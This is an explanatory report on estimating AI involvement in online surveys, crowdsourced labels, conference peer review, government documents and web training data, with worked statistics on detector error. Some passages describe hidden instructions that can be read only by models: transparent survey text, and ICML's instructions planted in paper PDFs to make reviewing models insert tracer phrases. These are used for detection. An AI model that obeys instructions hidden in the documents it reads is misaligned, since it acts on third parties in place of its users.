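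Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often respondents fail tests for AI. They first had 211 people take a survey in person and ran several agents through it. Of 12 tests, they kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. These included typing patterns and instructions in transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent can read. Among the people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, as did all of the commercial agents given only simple instructions. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk.

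The usual correction for detector errors gives an agent share of 3.7% on Prolific, calculated as (6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), and 39.5% on MTurk. The 95% interval for Prolific runs from zero to about 8%, so the sample of 200 can't establish that any agents were present there.

Both error rates could be different online. People at home may look up answers or paste text, so they may fail the tests more often than supervised people do. That would make the corrected shares too high. But the tests detected only two thirds of the surveys that a person and the agent ChatGPT Atlas completed together. They never detected an agent whose designer knew all the tests, though running that agent cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

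*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint based on 5,200 respondents, reports much lower figures, with agents producing 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. In an earlier test, the detector made no errors on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. That test was too small to rule out a false-positive rate of about 2%, which could explain all the detections outside MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and that Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector.

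Part of the gap on MTurk probably exists because the studies count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that someone sends to a survey link, and agents that maintain a platform account without human involvement. A typing test can flag any of these, as well as a person who pastes in text from a website. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but those ties don't make the distinction less useful.

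Human fraud can also look like automation. The researcher Litman found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and were answering for money, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Mercer (2026) found that no single screening method reliably removes bogus respondents, in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*.

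### Agreement between labellers

Methods that count words don't work when workers answer by clicking. But if several workers label each item, researchers can detect copying from the labels, because workers who copy from the same model also copy its mistakes.

Suppose workers label comments as toxic or not, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Now suppose 40% of the labels come from one model, which is also right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same comment.

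| Source of the two labels | Share of pairs | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 36% | 68% |
| A person and the model | 48% | 68% |
| The model both times | 16% | 100% |

The labels become less useful even though overall agreement rises to about 73%, which a buyer might take as a sign of better work. With three unaided workers per item, the majority label is right 89.6% of the time. When 40% of labels come from the model, it supplies at least two of the three labels on 35% of items, and the majority label on those items is the model's answer. Across all items, the accuracy of the majority label falls to 86.2%.

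The AI share β can be recovered from the agreement rate. If h is the rate at which two people agree,

agreement = h + β² × (1 − h)

β = √[(agreement − h) / (1 − h)]

This gives √[(73.12 − 68) / (100 − 68)] = √0.16, or 40%. With 10,000 items, each labelled by two workers, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 43%.

Small shares are much harder to measure because the increase in agreement depends on β². If the model supplies 10% of the labels, agreement rises only from 68% to 68.3%.

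The formula also requires the right value of h, the accuracy of unaided workers. Unaided workers who are 84% accurate agree 73.12% of the time, the same rate as the pool with 40% copied labels. An analyst who assumed 80% accuracy would therefore report an AI share of 40% when the true share was zero.

Knowing the workers' average accuracy isn't enough either, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items. If unaided workers are right 96% of the time on half the items and 64% on the other half, they are 80% accurate on average but again agree 73.12% of the time. Real comments surely differ in difficulty, so the analyst should measure h directly by having people label a sample of the same items under supervision.

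The formula instead underestimates AI use if workers use more than one model. If the 40% comes equally from two models whose errors are independent, the estimate is only 28%.

### Comparison with the buyer's own model labels

A buyer who suspects that workers are using a particular model can get a better estimate by labelling the items with that model. In the example, an unaided worker matches the model's labels 68% of the time, and a worker who copies the model matches them 100% of the time. The whole pool matches them 80.8% of the time, so the one-word formula from the start gives an estimated AI share of (80.8 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 40%. A true AI share of 10% would raise the match rate by 3.2 percentage points, about ten times as much as it would raise agreement between workers.

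This estimate is also less sensitive to a wrong human baseline. If the buyer thinks unaided workers are 84% accurate when they are 80% accurate, this estimate falls from 40% to 35%, while the estimate from agreement between workers falls to zero.

The buyer still has to guess which model the workers used. If the workers' model matches the buyer's labels only 85% of the time, the estimate drops to 21%.

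Zhang, Pang and colleagues also use labels from the buyer's own model, but their method scores individual workers. It uses only the comments that the model called toxic. It measures how often a worker and a colleague give the same comment the same label, then subtracts how often the worker's label for one comment matches the colleague's label for a different comment. A worker who copied the model's labels has called all these comments toxic, so the two rates are equal and the score is zero. Workers who read the comments notice where the model is wrong, so they agree more often about the same comment than about different ones.

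If the people and the model in the example are equally accurate and half of all comments are toxic, two people give the same label 68% of the time when they label the same comment and 56.5% of the time when they label different comments. Each scores about 0.115 when compared with the other.

Real models give slightly different answers each time, so copied labels don't score exactly zero. Zhang, Pang and colleagues examined this with five models on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of model answers. When the copied labels and the buyer's labels came from the same model, people still agreed more with each other than with the model. When the two sets came from different models, the copied labels often kept much more of their agreement with human labels.

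No real dataset records who cheated, so the researchers replaced some labellers with simulated cheaters who copied from GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. On the comparisons of model answers, their method had an average AUROC of 0.85 for separating cheaters from real workers, while the four other methods reached at most 0.70. For labelling hateful comments, it was only slightly better than the best alternative, at 0.85 compared with 0.84. Some real workers also scored lower than the average cheater.

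The method doesn't estimate the AI share, but its scores could in principle be used to do so. A pair of workers contributes to the average score only if neither copied from an AI. If 40% of workers copy all their labels, 0.6², or 36%, of pairs meet this condition, so the average score is 36% of what it would be in a fully human pool. Someone who had measured the fully human average by supervising workers could divide the observed average by it and take the square root to get the human share, 60%.

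Response times may also provide evidence when there is no text, but they are hard to interpret. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that unusual timing in one of their Prolific datasets might come from bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that the timing was not enough to show this.

### Tasks with known answers

Companies often include test items whose correct answers they already know. Ordinary test items mostly reveal carelessness, since a current model will usually answer them correctly. To measure AI use, a company needs trap items that a model reliably gets wrong and people usually get right.

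Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer on 90% of the trap items, and supervised people give it on 10%. If the pool gives it on 34%, the AI share is (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%. This assumes that workers use a model as often on the traps as on the other items. The traps also need to be replaced regularly, because a newer model may not make the same mistakes.

The same calculation works for preference questions, which have no correct answer, if there is an answer that models favour much more than people do. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected model users who could paste text, 16 named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

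### Indirect questions

The simplest approach is to ask workers whether they used AI, but many who did deny it. In the second Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers met strict criteria for having used a model, such as pasting text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. In Xu and Malkin's 2025 survey, no Prolific participants admitted using a model, including those whose pasting looked suspicious.

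Indirect questions let people answer honestly without incriminating themselves. In one form of randomised response, each worker privately tosses a coin. Workers who get heads answer "yes" whatever they did, and workers who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but about half the pool will say "yes" because of the coin. If β is the share who used a model,

share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × β

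If 65% answer "yes", the estimated share is 30%. With 1,000 workers, the 95% interval is about 6 points either way, compared with 3 points for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Matching the direct question's precision takes about four times as many workers.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. If a tenth of workers always answer "no" to be safe, the share of "yes" answers falls to 58.5% and the estimate to 17%. Workers may distrust a simulated coin toss on the buyer's website, so a real coin is better.

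A list experiment does not need a coin flip. The buyer randomly divides the workers into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other group sees the same four plus "I used a chatbot for this task". Workers report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the estimated share of chatbot users is the difference, 30%. This estimate is even less precise than one from the coin method. With 500 workers in each group and a typical spread in the answers, the interval runs from about 18% to 42%.

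Careless workers can distort a list experiment too. Workers who pick a number at random average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one. If a fifth of the pool does this, the estimate will be about 10% even when nobody used a model. Indirect questions therefore work better with attentive people who are reluctant to admit AI use than on a platform where many workers answer at random. They also work poorly for counting agents, which may not follow the procedure or answer truthfully.

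### Supervised control groups

Most of these methods need rates measured on people working without AI, which supervised workers can supply. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave their 12 tests to people in person, more than 16% failed some of them. Without this control group, the same failures online would have looked like widespread AI use. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live supervised sessions the strongest form of verification, but note that these sessions take far more staff time.

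A useful control group comes from the same pool of workers and labels the same items for similar pay. University volunteers may be more careful than the workers whose labels the buyer wants to check. Randomly choosing workers from the pool for supervised sessions avoids this problem, provided that those who refuse aren't mainly the ones who rely on AI, but supervision itself may still make people more careful.

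### Using an estimate for a whole pool

An estimate of the AI share across a whole pool is enough to choose between platforms, test a deterrent or decide whether to pay for verified work, but it can leave human opinion uncertain. Suppose that 60% of 10,000 survey responses support a policy and that AI produced 20% of the responses. Support among the human respondents could then be anywhere from 50%, if all the AI responses were in favour, to 75%, if none were. By comparison, sampling error alone is only about one point either way.

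A verified sample of 1,000 people would narrow the uncertainty to about 3 percentage points either way, so it would be more useful than the 10,000 unverified responses. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest the cheaper approach of recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only the high-quality participants to the main one. The buyer then has to check that this group still resembles the population of interest.

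An estimate of AI use can help researchers decide how many participants to recruit for an experiment. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* finds in simulations that undetected cheating at a rate of about 9% can shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. A larger sample restores the chance of detecting an effect, but it doesn't remove bias. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked MTurk participants and people they had supervised how ethical it is to use AI for surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in the supervised group. Excluding responses that failed the AI tests lowered the MTurk average to 1.22.

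An estimate of the share of AI use in a pool of workers can't justify withholding one worker's pay, and even a good test can be wrong about an individual. On Prolific, 12 of the 200 respondents failed the tests for AI. At the supervised group's false-positive rate of 2.4%, about five of those 12 would have been flagged wrongly. A researcher can leave all 12 out of the analysis with little loss of data and still pay them, as Xu and Malkin did with everyone they suspected.

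## Measuring AI use in peer review and public submissions

Like companies that buy labels, conferences and journals ask several people to judge the same item independently. The reviews are hundreds of words long, and several machine-learning conferences publish them, so researchers can apply the text-based methods directly.

### Conference reviews before and after ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues made the first large-scale estimates by fitting their mixture model to reviews from four conferences. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that a language model had substantially modified.

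| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% (2023) |

The estimates from before ChatGPT show how much AI use the method reports when there is none, and the later estimates are well above that level. EMNLP has no pre-ChatGPT reviews for comparison, and its estimate varies widely depending on whether the method uses adjectives, adverbs or nouns. The estimates for 15 Nature journals stayed within the method's error on text written entirely by humans.

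Liang and colleagues then divided the conference reviews into groups and estimated the AI share of each. The estimated share was higher among reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and among those from reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or less out of 5 or who replied less to authors. It was lower among reviews containing "et al.", which usually signals a citation. The researchers also compared each paper's reviews using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. For each paper, they identified the review closest to the average of all its reviews and the one furthest from it. The closest reviews had a higher estimated AI share than the furthest ones.

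These are associations between groups, and their causes are unclear. An overworked reviewer may submit late, reply little and use a chatbot without any of these causing the others. The associations also don't identify which reviewers used a chatbot. If models wrote 13% of the sentences in late reviews and 10% in the rest, a late review of 26 sentences would contain, on average, less than one more AI sentence than an on-time review of the same length. Nobody could tell which late reviews contained more AI sentences than average.

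### ICLR reviews from 2024 to 2026

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used a detector to classify reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. It classified 15,899 reviews, about a fifth of the total, as fully AI-generated, and Emi reported some AI involvement in over half. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. As a check, Emi also ran it on reviews from 2022. It classified about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated, so false positives at that rate can't explain the 2026 result.

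ICLR has not published its own percentage. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, the organisers ran two detectors on all submitted reviews. They told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to consider these flags when looking for low-quality reviews. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who made sound judgements but used a model to help with the writing.

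Two other studies give figures for ICLR. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) fitted the mixture model to each review separately and counted the reviews with an estimated AI share above 15%. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used MELD, the open detector that Noichl ran on philosophy papers.

| Conference | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences that a model substantially modified | 10.6% |
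| ICLR 2025 | Reviews with an estimated AI share above 15% | 26.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that MELD flagged | About 45% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews in which Pangram found any AI involvement | Over half |

The drop from 26.7% to 21% doesn't mean AI use fell, because the 2025 figure includes reviews that a model only partly wrote. The 2025 figure probably also includes some human-written reviews, because it comes from fitting a share to each text separately, a method that overestimated AI use in the Japanese grant abstracts.

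### A ban on language models at ICML

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviews. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of AI use under each policy.

| Measure | Ban | Limited use allowed |
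|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers put instructions in each paper's PDF that a model would read but a person would not see. These told the model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. In tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. The 1.5% figure is a lower bound, because the method catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and leave both phrases in the text, and because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

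The survey counts reviewers rather than reviews, and it includes uses that leave no trace in the review, such as asking a model to explain a paper. Only 1,311 of 17,886 reviewers answered, and the organisers excluded those they had already caught. Pangram's figure may include reviews that people corrected with grammar checkers, which the ban allowed. So the share of reviews that broke the ban could be anywhere from under 2% to about half.

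The effect of the ban is easier to measure than the level of AI use. The organisers randomly assigned about 1,900 reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two policies. The last row of the table comes from 500 reviews in each group. The measured difference in AI use between the groups is 12.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 19. If the detector has the same error rates in both groups, its false positives cancel out, and missed texts can only make the measured difference too small. The ban therefore reduced AI use, but many reviewers evidently ignored it.

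The policy made almost no difference to scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers who were allowed to use a model scored the same papers 0.002 points higher than those who were not (interval −0.067 to 0.071). This figure averages over all reviews, but the policy changed the behaviour of only some reviewers. If it changed 12.8% of reviews, AI use could have raised scores in those reviews by up to 0.55 points (0.071/0.128) and still be consistent with this interval. If it changed 69%, as the survey answers imply, the limit is about 0.1 points.

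Emi found higher scores in ICLR reviews with more AI involvement and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI. The scores could also be higher because generous or hurried reviewers use models more often. The trial avoids this problem by assigning the policy at random. Its results don't support Emi's claim, although they can't rule out a moderate effect.

### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

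If both authors and reviewers use models, reviewers' models might favour papers written in their own style. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, which scores papers from 1 to 10, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did. For AI-assisted papers, the gap was 0.63 points. The extra 0.38 points looked like favouritism, and it remained after Sharma and colleagues adjusted for subject area.

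But those averages compare different papers, so Sharma and colleagues compared scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points for human-written papers. The 0.10-point difference between these gaps was not quite statistically significant.

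Paper quality may explain the remaining difference. For each paper, the researchers set aside one human review at random, used its score as a measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. Where that score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above human ones, but for good papers the gap disappeared. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in this weakest group, compared with 28% of the human papers. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to any weak paper, whether or not AI helped write it, AI-assisted papers will gain about 0.11 points more on average (0.45 × 0.24, the difference between the two shares). This is almost exactly the observed difference, which could therefore arise without any favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

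Within groups of similar quality, the same comparison found no significant preference for AI-assisted papers, but the groups contained only 29 to 173 such papers, too few to detect a moderate preference. A regression that compared different papers still found a preference of about half a point among medium-quality papers. The detector also misclassifies some human reviews as AI-assisted, which would hide part of any real effect. Leniency towards weak papers is enough to explain the data, but some favouritism towards AI-assisted papers remains possible.

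When Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7. Its scores were 1.6 points higher than human reviewers' scores for human-written papers and 2.2 points higher for AI-assisted papers. Scores in real AI-assisted reviews were much lower than GPT-4o's, so most reviewers probably did not just copy a model's score, unless they used stricter models or prompts.

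Metareviews, the summaries that area chairs write, show a similar gap between people who use a model and the model alone. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI use in 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the metareview was AI-assisted. But when GPT-4o wrote metareviews itself, it accepted 19% of a sample of papers, while the conference had accepted 47% of the same sample.

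### Parliamentary texts, government documents and public comments

Outside science, the best evidence comes from official texts with long public archives. Suvanto and colleagues studied written statements in the UK parliament and motions in the Swedish parliament. For each country, they trained a separate classifier on texts from before 2021 and on versions of those texts that language models wrote from short summaries. They measured false positives on texts from 2021 and most of 2022. After that period, AI use rose steadily in both parliaments, and the classifier flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of UK statements from 2026.

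The classifiers may miss statements that a model only edited, because the machine texts were full drafts. The results also don't show that politicians used AI, since aides and speech writers draft many of these texts. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents, but such labels are rare.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources and averaged the share of each document's text that it flagged. The averages rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% for the American sources (95% interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%) by 2026. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise.

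The highest figure was 13%, for China's internet regulator, and the US Army journal *Military Review* reached 10%. The White House science office showed no sign of AI use, but the study had only five of its documents from 2026. If models had written a fifth of the office's documents, a sample of five would contain no AI-written documents about a third of the time. There are also few independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text, so the comparison between the countries is uncertain. Pangram helped fund the study.

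There appears to be no comparable estimate for public comments on proposed regulations. The methods would work, because agencies hold comments from before ChatGPT that could supply a human baseline, but the result would depend heavily on whether the estimate counted all comments or only distinct texts. Advocacy groups often give their supporters a letter to send in. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 comments, of which 40,000 are copies of one letter that a group drafted with a model. The other 10,000 are individual comments, and models wrote 1,500 of them. The AI share is then 83% of all comments but only 15% of distinct texts. Neither figure measures how many commenters are real people or hold the views they sent.

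An analyst would have to remove the copied letters before estimating AI use, since 40,000 copies of one letter are only one independent piece of text. The agency could then report how many people sent each letter and separately estimate AI use among the individual comments.

### Reviewers who rely on the same model

A paper gets several reviews because different readers notice different problems. If the reviewers all consult the same model, they may repeat its mistakes, as labellers do when they copy from the same chatbot. An area chair who reads the same objection in three reviews will take it as the opinion of three people, even if it came from the model.

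Gusev measured how much reviewers of the same paper repeat one another. A model listed the problems raised in each review and matched them across reviews. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, even though reviews did not list fewer problems in 2027.

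Pairs of reviews that MELD flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken points from a model and written them in their own words, which a detector of AI wording would miss. The overlap levels are uncertain because models did the matching and people checked only the lists of problems. A rise between the two years also appeared with three other models.

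Models can also overlook the same things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models criticised insufficient comparisons with earlier methods more often than human reviewers did, while human reviewers paid more attention to computing costs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a 2026 position paper, also found that AI reviewers express less diverse views than human reviewers.

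Even if one AI review is better than one human review, a second review from the same model adds less than a second independent reader would. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also describe the AAAI-26 conference, which added a single labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Because the AI review is labelled, authors and area chairs know which points came from the model, as long as the human reviewers don't consult it too.

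### Polished judgements and AI judgements

A detector may flag a review that contains a human judgement as well as one that doesn't. One reviewer might read a paper closely, find an error in a proof and have a model turn rough notes into a review, while another might upload the paper and submit whatever the model writes. Gusev found that MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. Polishing is also the use that reviewers report most often. In the ICML survey, 73.8% of the reviewers who used a model had it edit or polish their own text.

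An analyst can learn more by comparing what reviews criticise. Gusev had a model reword pairs of human reviews from before 2023 while keeping their points. Overlap in their criticisms rose by 0.5 percentage points after polishing and by 0.9 after a full rewrite from an outline. The gap between flagged and unflagged pairs is 4.5 points, so shared wording explains little of it. Reviewers who use AI may differ from the rest in other ways, but among reviews written before ChatGPT, those with high MELD scores did not overlap noticeably more than others.

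Some kinds of criticism can serve the same purpose as marker words. Gusev cites work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms taken from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. If AI were the only cause, the share of criticisms that came from a model must have risen by less than 16.3/(50 − 11.3), or 42 percentage points. This is a rough upper limit, but it concerns where the criticisms came from, which polishing a review doesn't change.

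Conferences can also ask reviewers who use a model to submit the assessment they wrote themselves. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, introduced for 2027, requires this, and also requires reviewers to disclose their use of a model and submit their exchanges with it. Organisers can then compare the assessment with the final review. A dishonest reviewer could break the policy by having a model write the assessment too, so the record is most useful for reviewers who follow the rules.

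### What organisers can do with an aggregate figure

Organisers can use estimates for a whole conference to compare policies, as ICML did, or to compare tracks and years, as NeurIPS (2026) did by running Pangram on submitted papers. In the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 28.5% in 2025 to 70.5% in 2026. In the track for datasets and evaluations, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. Such comparisons work best when the detector and its settings stay the same.

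If the figure is high, the next step is to audit a random sample. An organiser could ask 300 randomly chosen reviewers for their notes and drafts, and promise not to punish anyone for what they show. If 45 of the reviews turned out to contain a model's judgement, the estimated share would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A detector count can't provide this estimate, because it doesn't distinguish reviews that contain a model's judgement from those where a model only polished the wording. NeurIPS has designed an experiment that randomly offers some reviewers a built-in model and logs everything they ask it. The logs would show how reviewers used the model, so analysts could use those reviews to measure a detector's sensitivity.

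Organisers can also add reviewers. In Gusev's data, the three reviews of an ICLR paper together listed an average of 19.9 distinct problems in 2026 and 19.0 in 2027. If a fourth review added about five more, assigning a fourth reviewer to every fifth paper would restore the 2026 average. The extra reviewer would have to work independently, since a review based on the same model as the others would add less.

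None of this evidence justifies punishing a particular reviewer. An estimate that models wrote 21% of reviews doesn't identify those reviews, and a late submission or low confidence hardly changes the odds that a model wrote any one of them. A detector's result for a single review is stronger evidence, but it can still flag someone who followed the rules. If 10,000 reviewers used AI only to polish their text, as the rules allowed, and the detector flagged 39.5% of them, about 3,950 honest reviewers would be under suspicion. Gusev states that these labels must not be used to support action against individuals.

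ICML did punish reviewers, but it used the hidden phrases as evidence. The organisers rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had agreed to the ban and broken it. They checked every case by hand and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban. The phrases don't show whether a reviewer had also read the paper and formed an opinion, but the organisers didn't need to know this to enforce a complete ban.

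The position paper track at NeurIPS instead relied on a detector, Pangram. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, mainly because of their scores, and asked for evidence of how another 123 had been written. To limit errors, they ran the detector on passages of about 100 words rather than 250 to 350, which lowered the share of papers with at least 90% of passages flagged from 42.7% to 12.7%.

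Pangram had also flagged none of 159 comparable papers from 2022 as mostly AI-generated, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes human papers for AI ones. The evidence on permitted editing is much weaker. The organisers tested each kind of editing on only ten passages, and a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the ten. Papers were rejected only if many passages were flagged, which reduces the risk, but an author who edits one passage heavily with AI has probably edited the others in the same way. Authors could defend the 123 papers with a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI edits, but they normally had no appeal for the 178.

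## Estimating the AI-written share of training data

Companies that train language models on web pages have to estimate AI use in far larger collections than any conference or labelling platform handles. They want to know how much of the text is AI-written, which sites and periods the AI-written text comes from, and which models wrote it.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they need to know the AI share of the tokens in the finished training set. This can be quite different from the AI share of pages in the original crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open training set of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, and removing duplicates and low-quality pages cut more than half of those. One filter drops pages on which few lines end with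 punctuation. Chatbots punctuate carefully, so such a filter could raise the AI share. Developers should therefore make the estimate after filtering.

### Comparing snapshots and sites

The FineWeb team at Hugging Face noticed that models trained on the newest snapshots did well on tests, and wondered whether chatbot text was the reason. The team counted seven words and phrases typical of ChatGPT in each snapshot, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these terms stayed about level until the spring 2023 snapshot, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

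This count shows when AI text arrived, but the team couldn't use the phrases to estimate how much there was because they didn't know how often AI text uses them. People also write "as a large language model" when they quote or discuss ChatGPT. And since "delve" has become less common, the same list would now understate the growth of AI text.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the AI-written share of 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran an open version of the Pangram detector on 5.1 million pages, added a second detector for pages in English, and treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false positives. They had set the main detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in an English benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. A correction based on the benchmark would therefore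 have removed far too few false positives.

The table shows some of their corrected estimates. A site is central if many well-connected sites link to it.

| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

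The gaps between .com pages and .edu or .gov pages remained large after Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, length and centrality. The four types of address rank in the same order in Pew Research Center's detector counts.

The overall level is less certain. The second detector was nearly useless on web pages, so the estimates depend almost entirely on the first. The published diagnostics imply that, in the fitted model, the first detector catches at least 97% of AI text on English pages. But it caught only 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in benchmarks it had not been trained on. If that lower figure holds for the web, the share for English-only pages is roughly 45% instead of 33%. Correcting such an error would raise the estimates for .com and .edu pages by similar proportions, so the error matters less to a developer who only wants to know which source contains less AI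 text.

The comparison between languages is weaker. The detector caught 36% of AI texts in a benchmark of other languages, but that benchmark had no French, Spanish or Japanese text, and its AI texts all came from 2023-era models. If the detector catches 50% of the AI text on real pages in those languages, the AI-written share of those pages is about 12% instead of 17%.

The two least central of the six groups of sites hold 70.5% of the pages and account for about 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021. A developer could lower the AI share by taking fewer pages from these groups, but people still wrote most of the text on these sites, and it covers subjects that large sites rarely do. Visokay and colleagues give examples that include a Swedish rabbit breeder and an Elks lodge in Florida.

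A whole site should be easier to classify than a single page, just as a Twitter account with many posts should be easier to classify than a single post. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) combined detector scores from an average of 27 pages on each of 10,479 random sites in Common Crawl. It classified 4.3% of the sites as mostly AI-written, and 10% of those that the crawler first visited in 2024 or 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) also classifies whole sites. A developer can drop an almost entirely AI-written site from the training data, but this doesn't work for sites that mix human and AI pages, which the 2025 study suggests are common in search results.

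### Reweighting two sources

With an estimate for each source, a developer can lower the AI share of a training set by changing how much text comes from each one. Suppose that AI text makes up 10% of source A and 1% of source B. Equal amounts of the two give a blend with 5.5% AI text. If the target is 3%, and w is the fraction of the blend that comes from A,

10% × w + 1% × (1 − w) = 3%

which gives w = (3 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 22%. A training set of 1 trillion tokens would then contain 222 billion tokens from A and 778 billion from B. If B has only 500 billion tokens, the developer must either repeat some of them or accept a set of 643 billion. No choice of weights can bring the share below 1%.

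After reweighting, the estimate for B matters most. An error of one percentage point in A's estimated share changes the blend's estimate by 0.2 points, while the same error in B's changes it by 0.8 points. B's share is also harder to measure because, at 1%, it is about as large as the false-positive rate of a fairly good detector.

Reweighting can't separate the AI pages from the human pages within a source. The 222 billion tokens from A are still 10% AI text, because the developer picked them without knowing who wrote which page. In a set of 1 trillion tokens, cutting A from 500 billion to 222 billion discards 278 billion tokens, of which people wrote about 250 billion, or nine for every AI token discarded.

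Removing only the AI pages requires a detector that works on single pages. A detector with the English figures given above (72.5% sensitivity and a 4.5% false-positive rate) would cut A's AI share from 10% to about 3%. In B, it would discard about six human pages for every AI page it removed. Visokay and colleagues also found that false positives cluster on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacts to page templates, so a filter could delete most of a human-written site.

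### Does AI text harm the models trained on it?

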